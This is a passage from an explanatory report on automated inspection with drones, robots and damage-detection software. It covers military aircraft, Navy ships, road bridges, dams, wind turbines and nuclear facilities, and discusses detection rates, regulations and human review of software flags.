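| 34 points on a C-5, Dover Air Force Base | Hours | About 10 minutes |
| Large aircraft at its home base | About 6 hours | About 3 hours |
| C-17, Travis Air Force Base | Not given | Over 90% less time |

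The Travis figure comes from the drone maker Skydio. The home-base figure is probably the most useful for planning. Belanger said a drone needs about 40 minutes to photograph an aircraft, so if the inspection takes three hours, people spend most of that time on other work.

The C-5 trial at Dover in January 2024 was a useful test of whether Boeing's drone inspection method would work on another company's aircraft, since Boeing had started with its own and Lockheed Martin builds the C-5. Demarest (2024), in *Boeing expands drone exams to Lockheed C-5 with eye on broader fleet*, reports that two people could run the system after a few hours' training. The software drew boxes around anything that looked wrong, and experts reviewed the images and decided what needed fixing. The drone found missing paint, chips and other possible irregularities. Ken Jones, an Air Force maintenance official, estimated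 that the base might save a week or two over a year, according to C4ISRNet. That is a modest saving for a method that cuts hours of work to minutes, but Jones also valued the safety benefit, since inspectors otherwise have to climb a ladder inside the C-5's tail to a perch six storeys up.

Near Earth Autonomy told FLYING, for the article *NASA, Boeing Back Drone-Based Inspection of Commercial Airliners*, that the system was in beta testing at seven military bases by 2024. In their 2026 technical paper, Ransick and colleagues describe the next step as a service for any type of aircraft, at home bases and on deployment. The paper's abstract gives no detection rate. An owner would need results on a new type of aircraft before relying on the service for it, because the C-17 trials can't show how well the software finds damage under another aircraft's paint or around its fasteners.

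### Drones, robot dogs and a humanoid at Warner Robins

The depot at Warner Robins, which overhauls C-5s, C-130s and other aircraft, has attracted several robotics companies. In July 2026 it gave Asylon a contract to develop and demonstrate a system called MARIA on site. MARIA combines the company's Guardian drone with DroneDog, a four-legged robot originally built for security patrols. Asylon describes the aim as "unattended" general visual inspection, which refers to how the robots collect the data. Maintainers review the resulting photographs, laser scans and 3D views, which they receive through one program.

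The same month, Exyn Defense (2026) announced that it would bring its own autonomous inspection and cargo mapping to Warner Robins. The company planned a first demonstration in October and operational work from January 2027. According to AVweb, it repeated those dates in a letter to shareholders in late September but did not name the aircraft or the inspections involved. There seems to be no public report of the October demonstration, which may have been delayed or held without publicity.

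Asylon's robots were at work on the base in November. *Georgia air force base adopts robot dogs, drones to inspect airplanes* (Kovac, 2026) describes a robot dog with a high-resolution camera and a battery life of about 90 minutes, accompanied by a drone. Officials expect the pair to cut the time it takes to photograph and document an aircraft's exterior from days to hours. Jake Dickson, the depot's technical director, said, "There's always a human in the loop." More than half a dozen depot workers were learning to use the machines.

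The base had spent about $2.35 million by then and expected to spend $10 million in total. That would pay for two more dogs and three more drones, with the programme fully operational in late summer 2027. If the robots saved 40 hours per aircraft at $100 an hour (invented figures), the base would have to inspect 2,500 aircraft to recover the $10 million from labour savings alone. GAO's figures imply that the Oklahoma City depot handled about 133 aircraft in 2024, and at that rate 2,500 would take almost 19 years. The investment makes more sense if the robots also return aircraft to service sooner or prevent falls.

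On 3 December 2026 Asylon announced a further 18-month contract to add Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics. Asylon has not specified what Digit will do or on which aircraft, according to a UA.News summary of a report by AeroTime. A humanoid could in principle open panels or hold a probe, which the other two robots can't easily do.

Asylon also wants one operator to supervise at least five robots and expects tasks to take up to 50% less time. Whether one person can manage five robots depends on how often the robots need help. If each needs attention 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 8% of the time. If each needs it 20% of the time, that rises to 26%. These overlaps are tolerable if the robots can stop and wait safely, which is easier for a legged robot than for a drone with a draining battery.

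Supervising five robots also takes much less work than reviewing what they record. If each robot took 200 photographs in an hour, one person spending 25 seconds on each photograph would need about seven hours to examine all 1,000. The ratio of one operator to five robots therefore applies only to supervising their movement, and the depot would need more reviewers or some form of screening to keep up.

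| Project | What the company or base expects | Results reported by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asylon drones and robot dogs | Exterior records in hours instead of days | Robots operating at the base; no timings or detection rate |
| Exyn | Demonstration in October 2026, operations from January 2027 | None |
| Asylon with Digit | Up to 50% less time; one operator for at least five robots | None, as the contract had only just begun |

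### A damage detector for fighters

A Chinese research project provides much more detailed test data than any of the American programmes. *J-DDL* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that photographs and laser-scans a fighter after it taxis into the hangar. Software finds damage in the photographs and marks its position on a 3D model for a human inspector. The researchers mounted the cameras on rails because a drone might hit the aircraft. The rails give the system very little freedom of movement, which is reasonable for a costly aircraft that always parks in the same place.

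Training images were scarce, so the researchers pasted artificial damage onto photographs of clean surfaces. Their full collection has 8,091 images covering 11 types of damage. All the test images were real. The table gives precision, the share of the software's reports that were correct, as well as recall.

| Damage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Crack | 51.8% | 59.5% |
| Dent | 61.3% | 63.2% |
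| Scratch | 18.4% | 40.0% |
| Missing fastener | 62.6% | 80.6% |
| Lightning strike | 45.5% | 100% |
| All 11 types, as published | 71.3% | 64.4% |

The software missed about two in five cracks, so it is far from ready to judge photographs free of damage. Its perfect recall for lightning strikes may be based on very few examples. The published overall precision is puzzling because it is higher than the precision for ten of the 11 types. The simple average across all 11 is about 53%.

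Huang and colleagues also reduced the wrong kind of error for this purpose. They started from a standard program with a recall of 67.6% and a precision of 58.8%. Their changes raised precision but lowered recall, so the final version makes fewer false calls but misses more damage. On a fighter, where a missed crack can have far worse consequences than a second look, the original balance might be better. A lower reporting threshold could probably restore some of the lost recall.

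In a separate comparison, an experienced inspector found 31 defects on an aircraft in 3.1 hours, and the system reported 87 in 28 minutes. The paper doesn't say how many of the 87 were real. At a precision of 53%, about 46 would be, still more than the inspector found. But if most were reports of peeling paint, for which precision was only 24.5%, the number could be about 21. Checking all 87 on the aircraft would have shown how many were real.

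### Measuring the steel in a warship

Corrosion thins a ship's plates, often inside tanks where paint and dirt hide it, so naval robots usually measure thickness as well as taking photographs. An ultrasonic probe sends a pulse into one side of the plate and times the echo from the other side:

thickness = speed of sound × echo time / 2

Sound travels through steel at about 5,900 m per second. An echo after 3.39 millionths of a second means the plate is 10 mm thick, and an echo after 2.88 millionths means it has thinned to 8.5 mm. A crawler that records its position can take these readings across a whole hull and repeat them at the next inspection, so engineers can calculate how fast the hull is corroding.

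In March 2026 the US Navy and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, awarded a five-year contract to Gecko Robotics of Pittsburgh. Gecko Robotics (2026) says the contract is worth up to $71 million, with an initial award of up to $54 million. The work starts with 18 Pacific Fleet ships, including destroyers, amphibious warships and littoral combat ships. Gecko will begin work on these ships over nine months, according to *Robotics and Ship Repairs* (Stancy, 2026).

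Stone (2026) reports in *US Pacific Fleet to deploy wall-climbing, flying robots on ships* that Gecko's robots climb hulls, crawl through ballast tanks and fly through confined spaces. Cushman writes in *Gecko Robotics brings robotic inspection technology to US Pacific Fleet* that one of them, the TOKA 5, uses ultrasonic sensors. The readings go into Gecko's Cantilever software. The company claims that the system identifies repairs more accurately than manual inspection and up to 50 times faster. To judge this claim, an owner would need to know which inspection the system was compared with and how many thin areas each method found.

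Once an inspection has listed the thin plates, an engineer still has to decide whether to repair them. Suppose a plate was 12 mm thick when new and has lost 1.2 mm in six years. At that rate it will reach a 9 mm limit in nine more years, so it could wait for the next planned docking. An engineer might replace it now if the loss is speeding up, if the plate carries unusual loads, or if a deep pit could lie between two readings. The Navy's technical authority sets the limits, and a commander who wants the ship at sea has to work within them or obtain a departure. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Cantilever can approve limits or departures.

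Finding damage late is also more disruptive for ships than for aircraft. A yard that finds thin plates only after a ship enters dry dock may have to order steel, keep the ship there longer, and perhaps delay the next one. Measuring early therefore helps even if people make every repair decision. The Navy has set a target of 80% fleet readiness, and Gecko says its robots will help the Navy reach it by 2027, but inspection is only one of many things that keep ships in port.

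### Secrecy and where the drone comes from

Photographs of damage can be sensitive. An enemy who obtained a complete set would know which aircraft can't fly, and close-ups of a stealth aircraft might reveal how its coating wears. Photographs from the Hawaii trials went to a cloud database, and Near Earth Autonomy hoped people would eventually be able to call up an aircraft's history from anywhere in the world. That would make it easier for a distant specialist to review a doubtful mark, but it would also attract spies. A military service could keep photographs of its most sensitive fleets on an isolated network, although this would limit who could help review them.

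Secrecy also makes evidence harder to share. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that GAO left detailed readiness rates out of its public report on tankers. Detection rates for particular defects on a bomber would be at least as revealing, so outsiders may never see them. The service could still have a separate team test the software and keep the results classified, so its commanders wouldn't have to rely on the supplier's figures.

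US rules also restrict which drones the military can buy, because a drone with foreign electronics might leak data or depend on parts that an adversary could withhold. The Pentagon's Blue UAS Cleared List names drones that have passed checks on their cybersecurity and the origin of their components. According to Defense Daily's *Boeing Expanding Effort To Autonomously Inspect Aircraft*, the list includes the Skydio X10D, which Boeing used in its 2024 demonstrations. The checks don't cover whether a drone's photographs show cracks. A drone that Airbus or Boeing has approved for airliners may still have to pass them before an air base can use it.

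### Small fleets and battle damage

The US Air Force has about 20 B-2 bombers. If it took 600 photographs of each one every year, it would need two and a half years to collect the 30,000 clean images required for a clearance limit of 1 in 10,000, and 250 years for a limit of 1 in a million. Even then, the images would show only the same 20 airframes. Planted defects and images from similar aircraft can help with training, but for such a small fleet it is simpler to have people examine every photograph.

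Battle damage is even rarer in training data. Boeing's software looks for damage from ordinary use, such as chipped paint, missing seals and exposed fibres. A missile fragment can leave a small hole in the skin and cut a fuel line or structural frame behind it. An assessor must trace the fragment's path and open panels along it, much as a technician looks for a lightning strike's exit point. Software could point out the hole, but rating the damage by the hole's size would be dangerously misleading.

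The Air Force plans to spread its aircraft over many small bases in a war, and those bases will have fewer specialists. According to Aviation Today, Belanger argues that drones could help maintainers there decide quickly whether to repair an aircraft on the spot or fly it to the rear. A drone could send photographs to an engineer elsewhere if the link works. If an enemy jams the link, mechanics at the base can still look at the aircraft and touch it, so there is less need for software to judge damage alone than on a distant spacecraft.

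The commander may then have to weigh the risk to the aircraft against the risk to its crew. Suppose engineers estimate a 1% chance of losing the aircraft on a flight to the rear, and intelligence officers estimate a 5% chance of losing it to a missile during a two-day repair. Flying is safer for the aircraft but may be more dangerous for the crew, because they would be on board, whereas they could shelter during an attack.

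## What may be automated on bridges, dams and wind turbines

Drivers usually don't know when a bridge is damaged, so they rely on its owner to find the damage in time. In the United States, the federal National Bridge Inspection Standards therefore specify who inspects a road bridge and, for some parts, how close the inspector must get.

### Who has to be at the bridge

The National Bridge Inspection Standards, issued by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), grew out of a 1968 law and cover bridges more than 20 feet long on public roads. eCFR's *Inspection procedures* requires a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout every routine, in-depth and underwater inspection. Team leaders need inspection experience and must score at least 70% in an approved course, according to FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023).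 ENR reports that the team leader must stay on site even when the team uses a drone. Airline inspectors, by contrast, can review a drone's photographs at a desk.

Inspectors rate the deck, the structure that carries it and the supports below on a scale from 0 to 9. A rating of 2 or lower is a critical finding, which the state must address by a deadline it has set in advance. FHWA first proposed a threshold of 3 for the structure and its supports but lowered it after comments from states and others (FHWA, *National Bridge Inspection Standards*, 2022). A one-point difference can therefore decide whether a state has to act, and inspectors in the 2001 bridge study often differed by more than one point.

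Engineers also calculate how much weight the bridge can safely carry, using its plans and the inspectors' measurements. If the limit is less than 3 tons, the owner must close the bridge. If the limit is too low for ordinary trucks, the owner has 30 days to put up weight-limit signs. Software that detects rust in photographs helps only a little with this calculation, which needs the thickness of the remaining steel.

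The strictest rules apply to nonredundant steel tension members, which eCFR's *Definitions* describes as steel members under tension whose failure could bring down part or all of the bridge. They need a hands-on inspection, from within arm's length. Texas typically does this every 24 months, according to TxDOT's *Nonredundant Steel Tension Member Inspections*, and may add dye, magnetic particle or ultrasonic tests. A condition rating of 3 or lower for these members is a critical finding, and the state must tell FHWA within 24 hours if the bridge is on the National Highway System.

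### What a drone may replace

FHWA says in its published answers to questions that new technology may "supplement but not supplant" inspectors and their methods. These answers aren't binding, but a state would be taking a risk by ignoring them.

| Part of the inspection | What a machine may do | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| River channel | Photograph it from above | Looks for changes and examines worrying ones on site |
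| Parts that are hard to reach | Photograph them, which shortens lane closures | Leads the inspection at the bridge and rates the condition |
| Concrete and steel surfaces | Record visible damage | Taps or hammers doubtful areas and measures defects |
| Critical steel members | Look inside hollow beams too small to enter | Examines all other surfaces from within arm's length |
| Underwater, general survey | Scan with sonar | Interprets the scan |
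| Underwater, closer examination | Help the diver find the place | Dives |

FHWA also mentions things an inspector notices without looking for them, such as an unusual noise or the way a bridge moves under a truck. A drone hovering beside a beam would probably miss both.

Some evidence supports the arm's-length rule, since inspectors working from the ground in the Purdue trial found only 4% of the cracks. But that doesn't show that a good camera held at arm's length would do worse than an eye. FHWA already accepts images from borescopes and mirrors as the best available method where a person can't go, such as inside beams that nobody can crawl through.

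A state that wants fewer hands-on inspections may gain more from studying how a bridge would behave if a member broke than from studying drones. If engineers can show, using an FHWA-approved method, that the bridge would stay up, that member no longer counts as nonredundant. The state must still set inspection requirements for the member, but a missed crack in it is less likely to cause a collapse, so the state needs less evidence before relying more on photographs.

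Aviation rules separately limit the drone's movement. AASHTO Journal reports that state highway departments want routine permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's line of sight, including for bridge inspections. With that permission, pilots would walk somewhat less, but the same people would still judge the photographs.

### Japan's version of the rule

Japan requires a close visual inspection of road bridges every five years, less often than is usual in the United States. Inspectors put each bridge in one of four classes, from sound to in need of emergency action. Since 2019, the national guidelines have let the inspector use another method if they judge that it will support an equally good diagnosis. In principle, this allows more use of drones than FHWA's position does, but it makes one inspector responsible for deciding that a drone is good enough. The transport ministry publishes a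 catalogue of inspection technologies and their performance to help inspectors decide.

Few bridge inspectors in Japan seem to have adopted new technology. *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* (Murata, Koizumi and colleagues, 2026) cites a ministry survey in which practitioners said they hadn't done so because close visual inspection was still indispensable. They may come under pressure to reconsider, because by 2035 about 65% of Japan's bridges will be more than 50 years old, and the number of experienced inspectors is likely to fall.

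### The crack in the Interstate 40 bridge

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis, Tennessee. Its two main spans are steel arches, and long horizontal beams called ties hold the ends of each arch together, as a string holds a bow. If a tie breaks, the arch can spread and fall. On 11 May 2021 an inspector from a consulting firm saw a crack running through much of one tie and called 911 to have the traffic stopped. The bridge held, and no one was hurt.

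The Arkansas Department of Transportation, which was responsible for inspecting the bridge, soon found the same crack in a drone video from May 2019. A photograph that a boater had taken from the river in 2016 later surfaced and appeared to show it too. The crack had been visible for two years, and probably for almost five, but the department's inspectors had not reported it when they examined the bridge in 2019 and 2020.

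The department dismissed the inspector, saying he had not done his job properly. Federal rules already required an arm's-length inspection of ties like this one, and at that distance it is hard to overlook a crack that is visible in a photograph taken from a boat. The rules also require someone else to review each inspection report, but a reviewer who sees only the report can't tell that it omits a crack.

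The drone video was another chance to catch the crack, but nobody reported it in 2019. The crack was clear enough in the video that people found it in 2021, once they knew where to look. Recording a structure improves safety only if somebody is assigned to search the whole recording for damage and report what they find.

Repairs kept the bridge closed for almost 12 weeks, until the beginning of August. Investigators traced the fracture to a weld flaw dating from when the tie was made, about half a century earlier. FHWA's *Bridge Inspection* page lists a December 2021 memorandum on nondestructive testing of critical members made from the same type of high-strength steel. That was a sensible response, because ultrasound can find a flaw inside a weld before any damage is visible.

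### Whether software would have caught it

A long break across a painted beam is easier to detect than most cracks, so software trained on steel bridges would have had a fair chance of flagging it. Making sure that a person notices that flag among all the others is harder. *Evaluation of a UAS-based Bridge Inspection Framework with Automated Damage Candidate Suggestion*, by Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen, describes a test that gives an idea of the numbers. A drone took 1,282 photographs in 19 minutes under a 130 m concrete bridge near Ghent, Belgium.

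Their software marked 16,822 places in those photographs. They set its threshold very low so that it would miss fewer defects, and it often marked joints, dirt and spider webs as exposed reinforcing bars. A second program placed each mark on a 3D model of the bridge, removed those that fell on the road or the ground, and merged marks within 30 cm of each other, which left 1,813. A person went through them in about four hours, or eight seconds each, and kept 66, including 24 exposed bars and five cracks.

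Looking at all 1,282 photographs for 25 seconds each would have taken almost nine hours, so the software roughly halved the work. But it found only 42% of the damage that Bartczak and colleagues had marked themselves in 18 photographs. They had also used those 18 to adjust its settings, so it could perform worse on new photographs. It may have found a larger share of the damage on the whole bridge, because the drone photographed most places several times. That share is unknown because the researchers haven't yet compared their list with a conventional inspection.

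At Memphis, even software this weak might have helped, because people had missed the crack in the video. The software would have needed training on steel, and the department would have needed a rule requiring someone to respond to every flag on a tie and record the reason for dismissing it. Ranking the flags by crack length and the importance of the member would have put this one near the top. But if the department had let the software clear the video automatically and it had missed the crack, the record would again have shown no crack.

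### A filter that points inspectors to cracks

Murata and colleagues, most of them at Keio University, propose limiting software to marking possible cracks in photographs of a concrete bridge deck. The inspector uses the marks to decide where to look most closely, but still does the close inspection, measures the cracks and judges the deck's condition. The software doesn't estimate crack width, because the width depends on where somebody measures it and the inspector's own measurement is the official one.

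The researchers trained the software on photographs from eight bridges, cut into small squares. During training they weighted errors on cracks nine times as heavily as errors on the background, which reduces missed cracks but produces more false marks. Afterwards they deleted any mark smaller than 4 mm², since most false marks were short. They then tested the software on six photographs they had held back.

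| Test photograph | Share of crack pixels found | Share of marked pixels that were crack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 46% |
| 2 | 59% | 73% |
| 3 | 70% | 62% |
| 4 | 65% | 74% |
| 5 (white salt deposits) | 53% | 49% |
| 6 (white salt deposits) | 55% | 34% |

These figures understate how useful the software is to an inspector, because they count pixels and treat a mark as correct only if it was within 0.3 mm of the real crack. Software that draws a crack as a dashed line may find only 60% of its pixels and still show the inspector where it is. Murata and colleagues say that the software rarely missed a continuous crack altogether. That result matters most for a filter, but they judged it by looking at the six pictures and give no count of cracks found and missed. The test photographs also seem to come from the same eight bridges as the training photographs, so they are little evidence of how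 well the software would work on other bridges.

A more basic doubt is whether inspectors will still search the concrete that the software leaves unmarked. The researchers expect the filter to reduce automation bias because it only makes suggestions and the inspector decides. But they also want inspectors to check what the software has marked instead of searching everything, and the experiments on bridges and mammograms suggest that people search unmarked areas less carefully. If inspectors stop searching those areas, the software is in effect clearing most of the deck, even if an inspector signs the report.

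Inspectors who check only the places the filter marks could still find more cracks than they would unaided. If the filter marked 95% of cracks and the inspector confirmed them all, they would find more than an inspector who finds 70% alone. The researchers plan field trials with working inspectors, which should include some decks that the inspectors search completely before they see any marks, because otherwise nobody will learn what the filter misses.

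### The robots on Genoa's San Giorgio bridge

The San Giorgio bridge in Genoa has its own robots, whereas most inspection robots are brought to a bridge only for the inspection. The bridge opened in 2020 to replace the Morandi bridge, which partly collapsed in August 2018, killing 43 people. Its four robots travel on rails along the edges of the deck. Two wash the wind barriers and solar panels, and the other two reach under the deck with a long carbon-fibre arm to photograph it.

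The rails greatly restrict the robots' movement, but they let a robot return to almost exactly the same viewpoint each time. Software can then look for changes between successive sets of photographs, which is easier than deciding from a single photograph whether a mark is a crack or a stain. When the software finds something unusual, it alerts the engineers, who decide whether the change is real and whether to inspect the bridge in person, repair it or restrict traffic.

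The system seems to have no published detection rate, and it inspects only what a camera can see from outside. Court-appointed experts blamed the Morandi collapse on corroded steel cables inside a concrete stay, and photographs of the stay's surface might have shown little of the corrosion. The new bridge also has sensors in its structure, which are probably more useful than the robots for finding hidden damage.

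### Wind turbine blades

A wind farm suits automation much better than a bridge does, because it may have a hundred turbines of the same type and people are seldom underneath them. Operators inspect blades every six or twelve months, according to Chen's *Optical-Thermal Video Data Fusion for Near Real-time Non-contact Blade Damage Detection*. Most inspection methods take a lot of labour, require the turbine to stop and detect only surface damage.

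Drones are starting to remove the need to stop wind turbines for inspection. Perreira (2026), in *An autonomous drone inspects spinning wind turbine blades off Denmark*, reports an offshore demonstration in which the turbine kept producing electricity. Moving blades are hard to photograph sharply because the tip of a large blade moves at about 80 m per second, or 8 cm during an exposure of a thousandth of a second. To keep the blur below 1 mm, the camera must either use an exposure of about 1/80,000 of a second or follow the blade. The electricity saved may be worth less than the convenience. In an invented example, a 10-megawatt turbine at half power that stops for an hour loses about $400 of output at $80 per megawatt-hour.

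Software that finds and classifies defects in inspection photographs is already on sale. The wind company Boralex tried a system from SkyVisor on 49 inspections, according to Windtech International. The average time per turbine fell from 22 minutes to 8.6, which would save about 11 hours over the whole trial. The system classified defects with 95% accuracy and found 60 more critical defects than manual methods did. At that accuracy, about 37 of the trial's 742 defects would have the wrong label. Some of the 60 extra critical defects could be among them, so someone would have to examine the blades to check.

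Windtech International reports that another supplier, BladeEdge, advertises "98.8% confidence in data accuracy". A buyer can't compare this with SkyVisor's 95%, because the two figures measure different things and neither is a miss rate. The certification company DNV has announced an industry project to develop a standard way of evaluating AI in drone inspections of blades, which it describes in *Wind turbine blade damage detection using artificial intelligence (Blade-AI)*. Until such a standard is in use, each operator has to run its own test or trust the supplier.

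Many operators still rely on visual surveys and technicians on ropes, writes Rivers in *From renewable energy to critical infrastructure*. Rivers works for BladeBUG, which sells its own inspection technology, so she has a reason to make current practice sound old-fashioned. The same caution applies to an article in the trade magazine PES that promotes a rival to cameras. The article is still correct that photographs don't show failed glue joints or separated layers inside a blade, and that better image software won't change this.

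### Lower stakes or weaker rules

Judging by the cost model, lower stakes seem to explain a good deal of this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lost blade costs $500,000 and one missed defect in 100 leads to a loss. A miss then costs $5,000 on average, and with the review cost used earlier, software may clear a photograph if the chance of a defect is below 1 in 5,000. Showing that takes about 15,000 clean photographs, which an operator that takes 300 per turbine could collect from 50 turbines. For a bridge member where a miss costs $1 million, the limit is one in a million. At 1,282 photographs a bridge, showing that would require about 2,300 bridges, all of them different.

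Rules also affect how much of an inspection can be automated. A bridge owner with excellent software would still have to send a team leader, even to a small bridge on a quiet road where a missed defect might be no more serious than a broken turbine blade. A wind farm operator can often decide how to inspect its blades. Another article in PES criticizes much of the industry for treating inspection as an avoidable cost. Where that is true, the alternative to software may be no inspection at all, so even a mediocre system could improve safety.

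Comparing road bridges with structures that the bridge standards leave out, such as footbridges, retaining walls and the frames that hold road signs, could help separate the two explanations. Some of these structures can kill people if they fail, but the standards don't require their owners to send a team leader. If their owners have automated much more than the owners of road bridges, the rules are probably the reason road bridges lag behind. Nobody seems to have collected the figures needed for this comparison.

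Automation on wind turbines is probably reasonable where the stakes are low, and suppliers can probably sell it without publishing a miss rate because there is no common standard. But the stakes aren't always low, because technicians work on turbines, some turbines stand near roads, and a blade can be over 100 m long. Where a failure could hurt people, the operator should use a stricter limit or keep people away from the turbine until somebody has reviewed the photographs.

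### Dams

At a dam, the danger to inspectors can be very high, and so can the harm from a missed defect. US regulators class a dam as "high hazard potential" if its failure would probably kill people downstream, so the rating reflects part of the harm a missed defect could cause, rather than the danger to inspectors. On site, the danger is to divers. Near an open gate or a leak, the difference in water pressure can pin a diver against the opening, and deep dives carry other dangers.

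Robots that inspect structures underwater are usually small vehicles on a cable. An operator on the surface steers the vehicle, which holds its depth and heading automatically. The water is often so cloudy that the camera has to be very close to the structure. If the camera covers a strip half a metre wide and the vehicle moves at 20 cm per second, inspecting a dam face 300 m long and 50 m deep takes about 42 hours. Sonar covers a much wider strip and works in cloudy water, but it shows less detail. The US Federal Highway Administration accepts sonar for the general survey of a bridge's underwater parts but still wants a diver for the closer examination, because sonar hasn't been shown to find some of the smaller defects.

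A practical way to inspect a dam's underwater face is to scan all of it with sonar and then send a camera to the doubtful places. Any place left out of the camera inspection is in effect cleared on the sonar evidence alone. An engineer who knows where the joints and old repairs are should therefore choose the places, or at least approve the software's list before the vehicle leaves the water.

Surface images are a smaller part of the evidence at a dam than on an aircraft. Water can wash soil out of an earth dam from the inside, so engineers measure the water pressure within it and the amount and cloudiness of any seepage. Sensors can take these readings every few minutes, far more often than an inspector could. Interpreting them takes judgement, and people can get used to bad signs. At Oroville Dam in California, inspectors had known for decades about cracks in the concrete spillway and heavy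 flows from the drains beneath it, and had come to regard both as normal. In February 2017 the spillway broke up during a flood. After water began eroding the hillside below the emergency spillway as well, the authorities told about 188,000 people to leave their homes. Software trained on the dam's own history could easily have learned to treat the cracks and drain flows as normal too.

Dams are unusual among these structures because a failing dam can leave very little time for review. At Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976, workers saw muddy water leaking from the dam early one morning, and it collapsed just before noon. An automatic alarm is worth having in such a case, and it should sound without waiting for an engineer to confirm the reading. Ordering an evacuation needs more caution, because a false alarm can put thousands of people on the road at night and make them slower to leave the next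 time. The owner and the emergency services should agree beforehand which readings justify an immediate order and which an engineer has to check first.

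## When hazard keeps people out of nuclear plants and confined spaces

In parts of a nuclear plant, an engineer who doubts a photograph cannot go and look for themselves, as they could at a bridge, without receiving a dose of radiation. Tanks are also dangerous to enter, because rusting steel can use up the oxygen in a closed ballast tank, fuel vapour can explode, and it is hard to pull an unconscious worker out through a narrow hatch.

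Even where people are allowed to enter a hazardous space, the hazard can limit how often they do. Suppose an inspection takes half an hour in a room where the dose rate is 2 millisieverts (mSv) an hour (invented figures), so the inspector receives 1 mSv. The international recommendation for radiation workers is an average of no more than 20 mSv a year, and one person would reach that after 20 such inspections. A person can examine a robot's photographs afterwards without receiving any further dose, so the hazard is a better reason to send a robot than to let software judge what it records.

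### Inspecting a radioactive room

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Manchester with six UK regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Office for Nuclear Regulation. One of the workshop's examples was the AgileX Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled robot that regularly photographs a room containing radioactive material.

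People plan the inspection by giving the robot a detailed map of the points to photograph. They assume that the charging station is outside the room and that radiation will stay stable while the robot is inside. The second assumption matters because radiation gradually destroys electronics. For example, a camera that can survive 1,000 grays of absorbed radiation would last 100 hours at 10 grays an hour but only 10 hours at 100 (these figures are also invented). Before the robot enters, staff should test its brakes, camera and radio link, and cover any parts that would be hard to clean.

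Inside, the robot estimates its position by comparing laser measurements with the map. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that errors in this step could lead to missed inspections. If the estimate is wrong by a metre, the robot may photograph one pipe support twice and miss the next one, and both photographs will look fine. A numbered plate beside each support would let the reviewer notice the mistake.

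A separate safety system detects dangerous behaviour and corrects it. The developers use formal methods to prove mathematically that the program making these corrections follows its rules. This is much more realistic for a small program that stops the robot near a wall than for all the navigation software. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, add that the safety and control systems must be physically separate, so that one fault is less likely to disable both.

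Operators can often keep out of a dangerous place by controlling a robot remotely, without giving it autonomy. At the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion reactor in England, a team of five controlled a two-armed machine called MASCOT from outside, using controls that let them feel the forces on its arms. Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) cite this example in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*. They argue that remote control protects people but often slows the work, and that autonomy can recover some of the lost efficiency. However, an autonomous robot needs much stronger verification because there is no human to fall back on. They note that these views are often anecdotal, so a plant should time both methods before paying for autonomy.

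### When the robot loses contact or gets stuck

A robot needs to move autonomously if concrete or steel blocks its radio link. It can then stop, continue or go back. A wheeled robot can safely stop and wait for a while, but it will be stranded if the link never returns. Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection drone for underground mines that retraces its path and lands after losing its signal. Retracing is sensible because the route was clear on the way in, but it still carries some risk because the hazards in the mine included collisions and, at worst, a fire or explosion.

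A robot that may have to return alone needs to save enough battery power for the trip back. If returning from the farthest point takes 20% of the battery and the operator wants a 15% reserve, the robot must turn round when 35% is left.

A cable can supply both power and communications, but it can snag. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, operators lost contact with a robot called Quince in October 2011 when its communication cable failed, and had to leave it on the third floor of a reactor building. The plant's owner abandoned two more robots that had become stuck inside reactor containments, in 2015 and 2017. People were controlling all three remotely. The ability to return automatically after losing contact might have helped Quince, but it can't free a robot with a jammed track.

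A stranded robot can block the way for the next robot or for somebody who needs to reach a valve. Its battery can deteriorate and catch fire, and the robot becomes radioactive waste. Abeywickrama and colleagues call for recovery plans. A practical plan would include a hook on the robot, a second machine strong enough to pull it out, and an agreed point at which to give up.

The radiation dose a robot saves also depends on how often people have to retrieve it. Suppose a human inspection exposes workers to 1 mSv and retrieving a stranded robot exposes the recovery team to 10 mSv in total. The robot reduces the total dose as long as it gets stuck in fewer than one inspection in ten. If it gets stuck once in 200 inspections, the average dose is 0.05 mSv per inspection, a saving of 95%. This leaves out the dose from cleaning and repairing the robot. The saving would also matter little if the robot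 blocked something the plant needed in an emergency.

### What nuclear regulators say about AI

In September 2024 the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The document charts each AI system's autonomy against how serious its failure would be. It sets no requirements and is not official guidance.

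If failure would be serious but people have time to check the AI's output before anyone acts on it, the principles call for a robust check, because an error could otherwise stay hidden. If there is no time to check, the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the harm. There is usually plenty of time to check ultrasonic inspection data, but this does not help with data that screening software has already cleared.

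CNSC, ONR and NRC also say that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. A blind trial can at least measure how often inspection software misses the flaws in the trial, but it can't show how the software will handle data unlike any it has seen. The regulators rightly warn against using a weld inspection model on another type of metal weld without considering the model's limits.

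The NRC's own scale, in its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, runs from Level 0, with no AI, to Level 4, where the system operates without human intervention. At Level 1, AI assists people in ways that would not affect plant safety. At Level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. At Level 3, it makes decisions under human supervision. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 therefore depends partly on the possible consequences for safety, which the joint principles treat separately.

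The NRC describes the scale as notional and says that higher levels may need more scrutiny. In October 2024 it completed a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides and found them generally sufficient for AI. On a page updated in November 2026, the NRC now calls AI "super intelligence" but still reports the same conclusion.

### Qualifying software that learns

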